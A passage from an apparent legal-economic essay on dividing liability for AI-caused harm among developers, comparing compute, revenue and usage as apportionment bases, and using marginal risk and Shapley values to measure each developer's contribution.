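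Friedman's proposal divides damages among developers but doesn't solve the problem for which courts invented market-share liability, which is that victims may be unable to prove which company caused the harm. The other developers owe nothing until a court has held one company liable, and Friedman admits that the scheme will have little effect if courts rarely do so. A legislature could combine it with strict liability for catastrophes, as in the Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), but victims would still need that proof. Risk-contribution liability would address this problem better. If investigators had narrowed the source of an attack to three careless developers, each would first owe its own share, and the rest of the industry would cover whatever any of the three could not pay.

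Victims could not collect under any of these rules after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts. Trout points out that even governments are judgment-proof against risks to humanity's survival. Punitive damages and a tax could still make developers more careful, because developers would owe the money before such a catastrophe. But a legislature that adopted both would have to deduct one from the other. Otherwise, the developer in the example could expect to pay $1 billion twice for the same risk.

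## Training compute, revenue and usage as measures of a developer's share

A court that divides a loss by shares must choose a quantity to count, called the apportionment base. In the DES cases it was pills, and in New Hampshire it was gasoline. For AI developers, the main candidates are the computing power they use, their revenue and how much people use their models. None of these is as simple to count as pills, and a developer's share can more than double when the court switches from one to another.

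### Computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. For a standard design, a good approximation is

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the model's weights and the tokens are the fragments of words in its training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer then usually adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This takes more compute, and so does inference, which means running the finished model for its users.

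Inference needs only about two operations per parameter for each token, but it adds up quickly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's interface for outside programmers handles nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. If the model in the example carried all that traffic, it would use as many operations in 31 hours as its training took. Compute is therefore largely a measure of usage if a court counts inference, and a measure of development if it doesn't.

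Training compute roughly indicates what a model can do, so it is a suitable measure of a developer's share of liability for harms that take skill to cause. But it has become a less reliable indicator. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than the older GPT-4.5, because it had applied more reinforcement learning to a smaller model. Two models with the same training compute can also have very different safeguards.

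Developers have mostly stopped publishing training compute figures. OpenAI withheld the figure for GPT-4 in 2023, and competitors did the same for their leading models. Outsiders can still estimate a company's total computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does this for five American developers, counting research, training and inference together. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

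Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how uncertain its estimates of developers' computing power are. OpenAI has disclosed that its chips drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending is close, at 1.64 million, but for the end of 2024 the spending method gives about a third more than the power method. The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on an OpenAI memo to its investors that put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, and Epoch AI warns that the memo may be biased. If the two companies were splitting damages, each would have a strong reason to overstate the other's computing power.

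The relative size of Anthropic and OpenAI also depends on the unit of measurement. Anthropic had 42% of the two companies' combined power but 29% of their combined reported cloud spending in 2025 ($6.8 billion against OpenAI's $16.3 billion). If the two divided a $1 billion loss by share, Anthropic's portion would differ by about $130 million depending on the unit. Part of the gap may come from Anthropic's use of cheaper chips, so a court that counted spending would assign less liability to a developer that negotiated lower prices.

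A court could measure a developer's computing power more accurately than outside researchers can, because it can order cloud companies to produce their bills. It would still have to count that computing power toward the share of the company that uses the chips rather than the one that owns them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but Google rents some of it to competitors, including Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little computing power themselves.

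A charge on all computing power would discourage everything that uses chips, including safety research. A developer that ran a second model to watch for misuse would increase its own share. A charge on training alone avoids some of these problems but is easier to manipulate. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments, not final training runs, so a developer could lower its share by labelling part of a final run as an experiment. It could also reduce its training compute by training on the outputs of another company's model (distillation).

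### Revenue

Revenue has the advantage that companies already calculate it and auditors check it. But audited figures are often late or private. OpenAI is not listed on a stock exchange, and its audited accounts for 2025 became public only through a leak (capefearadvisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). Reports on more recent periods come from unnamed sources and conflict. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives about $50 billion for the end of both September and November. A court could demand the company's accounts, but it would then have to decide what counts as revenue.

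When a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an Anthropic model, Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as an expense. Until 2026, OpenAI recorded only $20 of a $100 sale through Microsoft. OpenAI has received no share of such sales since the two companies renegotiated their contract in April 2026, according to Epoch AI. The same use of a model could therefore add $100, $20 or nothing to the revenue used to measure a developer's share.

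*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus for its stock-market listing that nearly half of its revenue passes through cloud marketplaces, so the way Anthropic counts those sales matters a great deal. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported about $17 billion in revenue and OpenAI took in $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). If Anthropic had counted half of its sales at 20 cents in the dollar, its total would also have been about $10 billion.

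Other developers' revenue from AI models is hard to separate from the rest of their revenue. Google builds its models into its search engine and office software and doesn't price the AI separately. SpaceX, which now owns xAI and calls it SpaceXAI, reported $7.6 billion of AI revenue in the third quarter, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. But most of SpaceX's AI income is rent from data centres used by Anthropic, Google and others, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). A court that treated the full $7.6 billion as revenue from SpaceX's own models would count some of the same money twice, first when customers paid Anthropic and again when Anthropic paid its rent.

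A developer's revenue is only loosely related to the danger its models pose. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that about 11,900 large customers provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue over twelve months, and about 40 million smaller ones provided the rest. The average large customer paid $2.2 million and the average small one about $230, so one large customer adds as much revenue as nearly 10,000 small ones. But most large customers are established businesses, and a criminal may need only a cheap subscription.

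A court might try to count only revenue from misuse. Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. But those policies forbid many things that would never cause a disaster. A developer that never looked for violations would also report no such revenue, so this measure would perversely make Anthropic pay more because it had looked.

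The worst gap in a revenue base is that a developer could release open weights for free, earn nothing from them, and owe nothing for a model that anyone can strip of its safeguards. Developers could also reduce their shares by bundling a model with other products or giving it away. Even an ordinary price cut would lower a developer's share if people used its models no more than before.

### Usage

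Usage is the closest equivalent to the number of DES pills sold, because every use of a model might cause harm. A court could count users, tokens or hours of work by agents.

User counts are the easiest measure to understand but the crudest. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies a weekly total of nearly 1.2 billion. Google's Gemini app has passed one billion monthly users. The two totals are not comparable, because someone who opens an app once every three weeks is a monthly user but usually not a weekly one. User counts also give someone who asks for a recipe the same weight as someone who runs a hundred agents all day.

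Tokens measure the amount of work better, but developers divide text into tokens differently, and some models produce thousands of them in reasoning that the user never sees. A developer could also reduce its count by adopting longer tokens, without making its models any less dangerous. Agent hours, the time that models spend working on their own, may track the risk of an autonomous disaster more closely. But if one company's agent breaks into a network in ten minutes and another's takes an hour, the faster one adds a sixth as many agent hours, although it is probably more dangerous.

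An auditor could check all three quantities for closed models, because the developer's servers record them. Nobody can do this for open-weight models that people run on their own machines. Downloads are a poor substitute, since one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers. Usage figures also usually leave out models that a developer uses only internally, which may be its most capable. A count of inference compute would include this internal use if it covered all the developer's chips.

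If liability is divided by usage, developers with more usage pay more, even when much of that usage is harmless. That is reasonable for slow harm from ordinary use, such as bad medical advice, especially if the court counts only medical questions. It is much less reasonable for a cyberattack, because a billion people asking for homework help do little to make an attack more likely.

### How far one developer's share moves

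The table below gives the latest figures for the five developers that Epoch AI covers. Anthropic's revenue figure comes from interim accounts, which companies don't normally have audited, and OpenAI's comes from an unnamed source. The percentages are shares of the five developers' combined computing power and don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Developer | Computing power, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, estimated) | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Users, autumn 2026 |
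|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (28%) | $10 billion, unaudited | About 1.2 billion a week, unaudited |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (26%) | Missing | More than 1 billion a month, unaudited |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (19%) | $17 billion, unaudited | Missing |
| Meta | 1.00 million (16%) | Missing | Missing |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (10%) | Missing, because the published figure is mostly rent | Missing |

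Only the computing column is complete, and all its figures are estimates. Epoch AI's 90% range for Google DeepMind is about 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. That range would put its share between 18% and 36% if the other four developers are at their central estimates.

Revenue can be compared only for OpenAI and Anthropic. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue as $4.59 billion, and OpenAI's leaked accounts show $13.07 billion. If the two had to split a $1 billion loss in proportion to these figures, OpenAI would owe about $740 million and Anthropic about $260 million. Their customer numbers can also be compared, using Sacra's count of 40 million smaller customers for Anthropic and OpenAI's 100 million subscribers, though the two counts may not cover quite the same things.

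| Apportionment base | Anthropic's share | Anthropic pays |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | 26% | $260 million |
| Cloud spending in 2025 | 29% | $290 million |
| Paying customers in autumn 2026 | 29% | $290 million |
| Computing power in December 2025 | 41% | $410 million |
| Revenue in the third quarter of 2026, with cloud sales counted at 20% | 50% | $500 million |
| Revenue in the third quarter of 2026, as reported | 63% | $630 million |

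Anthropic's bill varies by $370 million depending on the base, though none of these calculations takes into account how dangerous either company's models are. The companies would have good reason to spend heavily on lawyers to argue for one base over another. A legislature that wanted a share rule would therefore do better to choose the base before anyone knew which company it would favour.

### Which market and which date

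A developer's share also depends on which total the court divides by. Google has 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, so the world total is about 20 million. The five developers together use 6.1 million, or less than a third. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that much of the rest is used for other work. OpenAI has 28% of the five developers' computing power but about 9% of the world's. If a court used the world total to divide a $1 billion loss under several liability, OpenAI would pay about $90 million instead of $280 million. Most of the remainder would be assigned to companies that use AI chips for purposes such as recommending advertisements, and the victims could not collect that part because those companies would have done nothing wrong.

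The market should therefore contain only models that could have done the harm. If tests showed that only the three largest developers in the table had a model capable of a particular attack, OpenAI's share of the loss would rise to 39% and SpaceXAI would owe nothing. *Sindell*'s wording suggests a similar limit for DES. Applying this limit to AI requires evidence of what old models could do, so developers would have to keep copies of models they had withdrawn.

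Whether the market should be national or worldwide depends on how the harm happened. If a model gave bad medical advice to people in one state, a court can count the questions asked from that state. But an attacker can use a model from anywhere, so a national market would leave out likely sources. The figures for a worldwide market are incomplete. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only American developers so far, although it acknowledges that the leading Chinese ones are competitive.

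The date used to calculate a developer's share can matter as much as the measure. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. If a model trained in 2025 helped a criminal in September 2026, Anthropic's share of the two companies' revenue would be 26% using the year of training and 63% using the quarter in which the harm occurred.

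DES courts looked at sales around the time of the pregnancy, not when the cancer appeared. For a closed model, the equivalent is the date the attacker used it. With an open-weight model, the attacker may have downloaded a copy years earlier, so downloads should count from the model's release until the attack. A developer does most of its training before anyone can use the model, so a court measuring shares by training compute should add up the compute behind each model available on the date of the attack, regardless of when the developer trained it. For harm that built up over ten years, a court would need separate shares for each year, weighted by how much of the harm occurred that year.

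### Thresholds in current law

Some AI laws already set thresholds for training compute and revenue. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It places its heaviest duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model in the earlier example, at 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, would be just above the EU threshold and far below the American one.

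The EU AI Act also lets the European Commission consider how many people use a model, and it treats 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign of a large effect on the market. It requires developers to record their training compute and give regulators the figure on request. So legislators think that compute, revenue and usage can all be measured, at least roughly, and European officials may be able to obtain figures that the public cannot.

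A compute threshold only determines which developers a law covers, so a rough estimate is usually enough to apply it. Dividing liability by share requires more precision. Suppose regulators estimate that a developer used 8 × 10²⁶ operations, and the estimate may be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The true figure is still above a threshold of 10²⁶. But if the developer had to split a loss in proportion to compute with a competitor that certainly used 8 × 10²⁶ operations, its share could be anywhere from 33% to 67%.

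California's revenue test would produce even stranger results if used to measure a developer's share, because it counts a company's entire revenue. That makes sense for deciding whether the company can afford to comply. Alphabet, Google's parent, had $127.58 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). If a court divided a loss among Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI by total revenue, Alphabet would pay 83% of it, largely because of its advertising revenue.

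Fixed thresholds also go out of date. Friedman warns that new designs may reach dangerous capabilities at a smaller scale than lawmakers expected. The Future of Life Institute's model bill suggests a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which each state can change, but also requires that the model be capable of causing a catastrophe. Its drafters evidently didn't think compute should determine what each developer pays, because when several developers contributed to the same model, the bill divides the loss by how much each contributed to the harm.

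### Weighting a base by test results

A court could correct any of the three bases by multiplying it by a measure of danger, as Rostron proposed for other products. One version would give each developer a score of

usage × capability × safeguard failure rate,

and divide the loss in proportion to the scores. Capability is the fraction of test attacks that the model completes when it tries, and the safeguard failure rate is the fraction of harmful requests that it agrees to help with.

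Suppose developer A has 80% of the usage and B has 20%. Both models complete half of the test attacks, but A's safeguards fail 1% of the time and B's fail 5% of the time. The scores are 80 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.4 for A and 20 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5 for B. A would therefore pay $444 million of a $1 billion loss, instead of $800 million based on usage alone. If A halved its failure rate, its payment would fall to $286 million. None of the unweighted bases would reward that improvement. For open-weight models, testers should set the failure rate near 100%.

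The weights should come from tests that the developer has not seen, or it could train its model to refuse the test requests and little else. They also have to be specific to the type of harm, because a model that is good at writing malicious code may be poor at biology. Even an accurate score measures the danger of each developer's models separately, not the developer's marginal risk, which is the difference its conduct makes to total risk.

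Random error is easier to deal with. If testers put 100 harmful requests to B's model and it helps with five, the true failure rate could plausibly be between 1.6% and 11.3%. Even if A's original rate is known exactly, B's share could be anywhere from 29% to 74%. With 10,000 requests and 500 failures, the range for B's share narrows to between 53% and 58%. The extra tests would cost very little compared with a $1 billion loss.

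## Measuring each developer's own contribution to the risk

A score built from usage and test results treats each developer as if it were the only one. If a criminal whom one company turns away can get the same help from another, the first company's models may add little to the total danger, however badly they score. Marginal risk takes this into account. Let *N* be the set of all active developers, and let *v*(*S*) be the probability of a catastrophe in a given year if only the developers in some set *S* were active. Developer *i*'s marginal risk is

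*v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*).

This is but-for causation expressed as a number. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, write the but-for test the same way, with the victim's damages in place of the probability. They also explain why the test can go badly wrong when several parties are involved.

### Three ways to reach a 3% risk

Suppose developers A, B and C together create a 3% risk of catastrophe each year. The risk each one adds depends on how their risks combine.

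The risks may be independent, with each company's model having about a 1% chance of causing an accident whatever the others do. If A closed down, the total risk would fall from 3% to about 2%, so A's marginal risk is about 1%, and the three marginal risks add up to approximately the total. More precisely, for the total to be 3%, each developer alone must create a risk of 1.01%, which makes each marginal risk 0.99% and their sum 2.97%. The missing 0.03 percentage points are the probability that more than one model would cause a catastrophe in the same year. This gap is tiny only because the risks are small. If each developer had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total would be 87.5%, but the marginal risks would be 12.5% each and add up to only 37.5%.

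Or the models may be interchangeable. Suppose a group of attackers has a 3% chance of succeeding if they can get any one of the three models. If A closes down, they use B's model instead and the risk stays at 3%. The same is true if B or C closes down. Each developer's marginal risk is zero, so a charge based on it would raise nothing.

Finally, the attackers may need A's model for one step and B's for another, and have no use for C's. Removing either A or B then removes the whole risk, so each has a marginal risk of 3%. These add up to 6%, double the actual risk.

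| | Independent risks | Any one model is enough | A and B are both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk of A, B and C | 0.99%, 0.99%, 0.99% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 3%, 3%, 0% |
| Sum of marginal risks | 2.97% | 0% | 6% |
| Shapley value of A, B and C | 1%, 1%, 1% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 1.5%, 1.5%, 0% |

If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $30 billion a year in every column. A tax on marginal risk would raise $29.7 billion in the first column, nothing in the second and $60 billion in the third.

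Collecting too little in damages also weakens deterrence. *Causation and the incentives of multiple injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) gives an example in which two firms can each pollute a river. Pollution from one firm alone kills 70 fish, and pollution from both kills 100. Suppose each fish is worth $1 and each firm could stop polluting for $49. It would be best for both to stop, since that costs $98 and saves $100 worth of fish. But if both pollute and each pays only for its marginal harm, each owes $30, for 100 − 70 = 30 fish. Neither will spend $49 to avoid a $30 bill, so both may go on polluting.

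Shavell had shown that the but-for rule can also produce a good outcome, because a firm that expects the other to stop would owe $70 if it continued, so it stops too. Lando and Schweizer add that the firms are not guaranteed to reach this outcome. They find that the bad outcome is possible only when harms overlap, as with the fish and the interchangeable models. When harms compound, as they do if A and B are both needed, the but-for rule deters well enough.

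### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value avoids charging too much or too little in total. Each developer pays for the risk it adds when it enters the market, averaged over every order in which the developers could enter one at a time. If the models are interchangeable, the first developer to enter adds 3% and the others add nothing. Each developer enters first in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1%. If A and B are both needed, whichever enters later adds the 3%. Each does so in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5%.

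In symbols, with *n* developers in total and *s* in the set *S*, developer *i*'s Shapley value is the sum, over every set *S* that includes *i*, of

[(*s* − 1)! (*n* − *s*)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)].

The second bracket is what *i* adds to the others in the set. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly those others arrive before *i*. For independent risks, Dehez (2023), in *Dividing the expected payoff resulting from joint actions*, gives a shortcut. If the three developers' separate probabilities are *p*, *q* and *r*, the first one's value is

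*p* × (1 − *q*/2 − *r*/2 + *qr*/3).

At 1.01% each, this comes to exactly 1%.

An example from Ferey and Dehez shows what the averaging achieves. Three firms release a chemical into a fish pond, and the fish die if the water receives more than 75 units. Firm 1 releases 50 units, and firms 2 and 3 release 30 each. Firm 1's discharge is necessary to kill the fish but not enough alone, and adding the discharge from either of the other firms is enough to kill them.

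| Order of arrival | Firm whose arrival kills the fish |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 |

Firm 1 pays two-thirds of the damage and the other two firms pay a sixth each. Under the but-for test, firm 1 would pay for everything and the other two would pay nothing, although firm 1 could not have done the damage without one of them. The split of two-thirds, one-sixth and one-sixth would also suit an attack that needed developer A's model and either B's or C's.

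In the river example, a firm's Shapley value is the average of the 70 fish it kills if it is the only polluter and the 30 it adds if the other firm pollutes too. The average is 50 fish, so the firm's bill is $50, just enough to make it spend the $49. Lando and Schweizer show that under a negligence rule the Shapley value gives firms the right incentives in general, provided they act at the same time. It may not do so under strict liability or a tax, because when companies split a bill, each saves only part of the loss it prevents.

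### Which principles justify the Shapley value

The case for the Shapley value is that no other rule satisfies four conditions at once, which Ferey and Dehez translate into legal terms:

- The defendants' payments add up to the victim's loss, no more and no less.
- A defendant that adds nothing to any group pays nothing, like a motorist who was speeding on a distant road when the others caused the harm.
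- Two defendants that add the same amounts pay the same.
- If a case involves two separate losses, the total that each defendant pays doesn't depend on whether the court tries them together.

*Responsibility for Cartel Damages* (Napel and Welter, 2022) makes a similar argument for dividing the damages that members of a price-fixing cartel owe their customers.

Most people would accept the conditions about full payment and irrelevant parties. The equal treatment condition is more open to dispute, because under it each defendant's share depends only on what that defendant caused, not on how badly it behaved. A developer that tested its model for months would pay as much as one that did not test at all, if the two models added the same risk. Courts can correct this by giving the defendants different weights. Ferey and Dehez (2016) point out in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley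 Value* that the English Court of Appeal in effect did so in *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), without mentioning game theory. Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, tripped on her employer's forecourt, and a hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The fall accounted for £53,945 of her loss and the amputation for £112,008. The judges made the bank pay all of the first sum and 25% of the second, or £81,947, and the hospital pay the remaining £84,006. With equal weights, the bank would have paid £109,949.

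*Webb* was a fairly easy case because the bank and the hospital had harmed her one after the other. In *How to share joint liability*, Dehez and Ferey (2013) call a judgment acceptable if no group of defendants pays less than the harm it would have caused alone, or more than the harm it added to what the others caused. Acceptable judgments always exist when each wrong worsens the harm from earlier ones, and the Shapley value is one of them. But none exist when AI models are interchangeable. The test would require each developer to pay for at least 3%, because it alone would have created the full 3% risk, and also to pay nothing, because it added no risk to what the other two had created. The Shapley value still gives each developer a share, but a developer would have a respectable argument against it.

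A further weakness, more important for safety, is that the Shapley value is the same whether any one of three models is enough for an attack or the attack needs all three. Each developer's share is 1% in both cases. Dehez relies on the general result behind this, which is that the value doesn't change if each group is measured by what would be lost without it instead of by what it could do alone. But a regulator can prevent an attack that needs all three models by restraining any one developer, whereas it has to restrain all three developers if one model is enough. The Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide costs, but a regulator that wants to know where a safeguard would do most good should look at marginal risk and at how the risk changes when several developers adopt the safeguard together.

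### How much a court would have to know

With *n* developers, the full calculation needs a value of *v* for each of 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups. Three developers form 7 groups, five form 31 and ten form 1,023. Sampling a few thousand orders at random can shorten the work, but somebody must still supply the values. In a damages case, the court can observe only the loss that all the defendants caused together, so the values for all the smaller groups are hypothetical.

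The court must also decide whether "without the developer" means without its activity or only without its negligence, a distinction Lando and Schweizer draw. In another of their examples, two firms are each allowed to emit 10 units of a pollutant. A emits 15 and B emits 25, and the harm is the square of the total, 40² = 1,600. If A had kept to its limit, the harm would have been 35² = 1,225, so A's negligence added 375. If A had emitted nothing, the harm would have been 25² = 625, so its activity added 975.

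An AI developer's contribution to the risk could be measured by comparing its release with a more careful release or with no release at all. Negligence law normally uses the more careful release. But Lando and Schweizer suggest that a court may instead compare the activity with no activity at all when nobody can tell what care would have changed, as often happens with AI. A tax on risk should compare the release with no release, since even a careful developer creates some danger.

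### What bank regulators have tried

Since the financial crisis of 2008, economists have tried to solve a similar problem, measuring how much each bank contributes to the risk that the whole financial system will collapse. Viral Acharya and colleagues proposed marginal expected shortfall, which is a bank's average loss when the market as a whole is doing worst. CoVaR, from Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier, is instead the loss that the financial system will exceed only rarely, say 5% of the time, when the bank is in trouble. The bank's contribution is that figure minus the same figure when the bank is in its normal state.

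The two measures can rank banks in opposite orders. Suppose that over 1,000 weeks the system loses 20% in the 10 worst weeks, 5% in another 40, and nothing in the rest. Bank A loses 10% in all 50 bad weeks and in 200 of the weeks when the system loses nothing. Bank B loses 10% in the 10 worst weeks and nothing in the others.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss in the system's worst 50 weeks | 10% | 2% |
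| System loss exceeded in at most 5% of the bank's bad weeks | 5% | 20% |
| The same figure for the bank's normal weeks | 0% | 0% |

Bank A is five times as risky as bank B when measured by marginal expected shortfall, but B is four times as risky as A when measured by CoVaR. Neither figure establishes that a bank caused anything, because B may just be the first bank hurt in every crash.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, have instead applied the Shapley value. They use a model of the banking system to estimate the risk from every group of banks, then divide the total risk among the individual banks. The results are only as accurate as the model. Regulators mostly use a cruder method to set extra capital requirements for the largest banks. The Basel Committee, which writes the international standards, scores each bank on its size,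 its links to other institutions, how easily others could replace it, its complexity and its cross-border business.

AI regulators would have even less data. Both statistical measures need a long record of prices that includes several bad periods, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes. The Basel score is the more realistic model, but like the compute, revenue and usage measures, it describes the institution rather than what would happen without that institution.

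### Evidence about AI developers

Capability thresholds are the simplest evidence available. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, for example, defined "High" and "Critical" capability levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Like the compute thresholds in current law, these levels can determine which developers belong in *N* but not how much risk each one adds. Developers that write their own thresholds may also set them differently.

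Safety tests provide numbers, but testers usually examine one model at a time, and marginal risk depends on the combination of models available. Testers could measure marginal risk directly by giving simulated attackers access to different sets of models. Suppose 30% of attackers succeed with all the models and 28% succeed without A's, so A appears to add two percentage points. If each figure comes from 200 attempts, sampling error alone is about nine points either way, and the true difference could be anywhere from −7 to +11. Narrowing the error to one point would take about 16,000 attempts with each set of models. That may be affordable if software plays the attackers, but probably not if testers must recruit people.

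Marginal risk is inherently hard to estimate because it is usually a small difference between two larger, uncertain numbers. The Shapley value is less affected by this problem when models are interchangeable, because it also counts the risk a developer adds to smaller groups of developers, where the differences are larger.

Incident records help with common harms, such as bad medical advice, but not with catastrophes that have not happened. Ruling out an annual risk above 3% with the usual 95% confidence would take 99 years without a catastrophe, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout.

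The remaining source of estimates is expert judgement. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median probability given for an AI-caused extinction-level event was 5%, and a tenth of respondents put it at 25% or more. He also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, puts the risk between 10% and 25%, and that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts it above 50%. These estimates of *v*(*N*) differ by a factor of ten, and none of them covers *v* for any smaller group.

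The disagreement about the total risk matters less when a court is dividing a loss that has already occurred. The court needs only the developers' relative contributions, which may not change even if every risk is ten times as high as it thought. A tax authority also needs the total, because the size of its bills depends on it. In both cases, somebody would have to ask experts a more specific question than those in the surveys: how much lower would the risk be if this developer had not released this model?

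### Marginal risk in the developers' own rules

Developers already use marginal reasoning to decide how strict their own safeguards should be. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to lower its safeguards if another company released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened, conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It also had to keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in effect in 2025 had a similar provision in a footnote. If a competitor passed one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its addition to the risk would be small. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press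 the US government to act.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. This is close to a but-for test, and like that test it fails when any one of several models would be enough for an attack, because then none of them uniquely enables it.

These clauses are partly reasonable, since a safeguard that inconveniences customers without stopping anyone is wasteful. But they let each company measure its contribution as if it arrived last, after others had already done the damage. The Shapley value would also count the company's contribution in the orders where it arrived first.

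Suppose A's safeguards fail on 10% of harmful requests and B's and C's fail on 1%. B sees that attackers can use A's model and lets its own failure rate rise to 9%, and C does the same. Each may be right that its change adds almost nothing to the risk at the time. Now A repairs its safeguards. The danger remains because attackers can go to B or C, and each can cite the other as a reason not to tighten its safeguards again. OpenAI's condition that it must stay stricter than its competitor prevents failure rates from rising above A's original 10%, but it doesn't make any company restore its earlier safeguards. A clause that made the relaxation expire after a few months, unless the company proved again that a less protected model was still available, would deal with much of this problem.

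### When one developer hurries the others

The analysis so far assumes that each developer's rivals would behave the same way without it. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who runs xAI, making the same assumption. Musk said he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". But a new competitor can change how fast the others move. Friedman argues that developers that divert money and computing power to safety may lose ground to those that don't, so each has a reason to cut corners when another pulls ahead.

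Whether this counts as part of a developer's contribution depends on how the court defines *v*. Suppose three developers, A, B and C, each create a 1% risk in a race that A started. If the court removes A and holds the others' conduct fixed, the total risk falls from 3% to 2%, so A's marginal risk is 1%. If the court instead assumes that B and C would have tested for longer without A and created a risk of only 0.75% each, the total falls to 1.5%, so A's marginal risk is 1.5%. B's and C's marginal risks are still 1% each, so the three add up to 3.5%, more than the total risk. The Shapley values add up to 3%, with 1.25% for A and 0.875% each for B and C. This method splits the extra risk from each rival's haste equally between that rival and A.

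The effect can also go the other way. If A's customers and engineers would have moved to B and C, the risk without A might have been 2.8%, and A's marginal risk would be only 0.2%. A very careful developer that takes business from reckless ones could even have a negative marginal risk, which gives every developer a reason to claim that it fits this description.

I expect courts to be reluctant to hold A liable for its rivals' haste in many cases, with good reason. The judges in *Webb* did hold the bank partly responsible for the hospital's later mistake, but an injured employee has to see a doctor, whereas nobody forces a company to skip its safety tests because a rival has released a model. Competition law also encourages companies to release better products sooner. A court could reasonably hold A liable for its rivals' haste when A's own release was careless and internal documents show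 that it led them to drop particular tests. A regulator that sets a tax need not prove wrongdoing, but it would have to estimate how fast the industry would have moved without A, which is probably the least certain number in the calculation.

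## Whether share-based liability makes competing developers take more care

A developer can respond to liability without knowing the whole industry's risk, as long as it knows how much a precaution would reduce its own liability. Suppose developers A, B and C each have a 0.2% chance per year of causing a $1 trillion loss, and each has assets of $300 billion. A can halve its risk for $500 million a year. This would prevent an expected loss of $1 billion a year (0.1% of $1 trillion), twice what the precaution costs. Whether A takes the precaution depends on the liability rule.

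### One precaution under four rules

Assume at first that liability is strict and that two catastrophes never happen in the same year. If victims can always identify the responsible developer and collect everything it owes, A expects to pay $2 billion a year without the precaution and $1 billion with it. It saves $1 billion, so it takes the precaution.

But A cannot pay more than $300 billion, so its expected payment is 0.2% of that, or $600 million a year. The precaution would halve this, saving A $300 million a year, so A will not spend $500 million on it.

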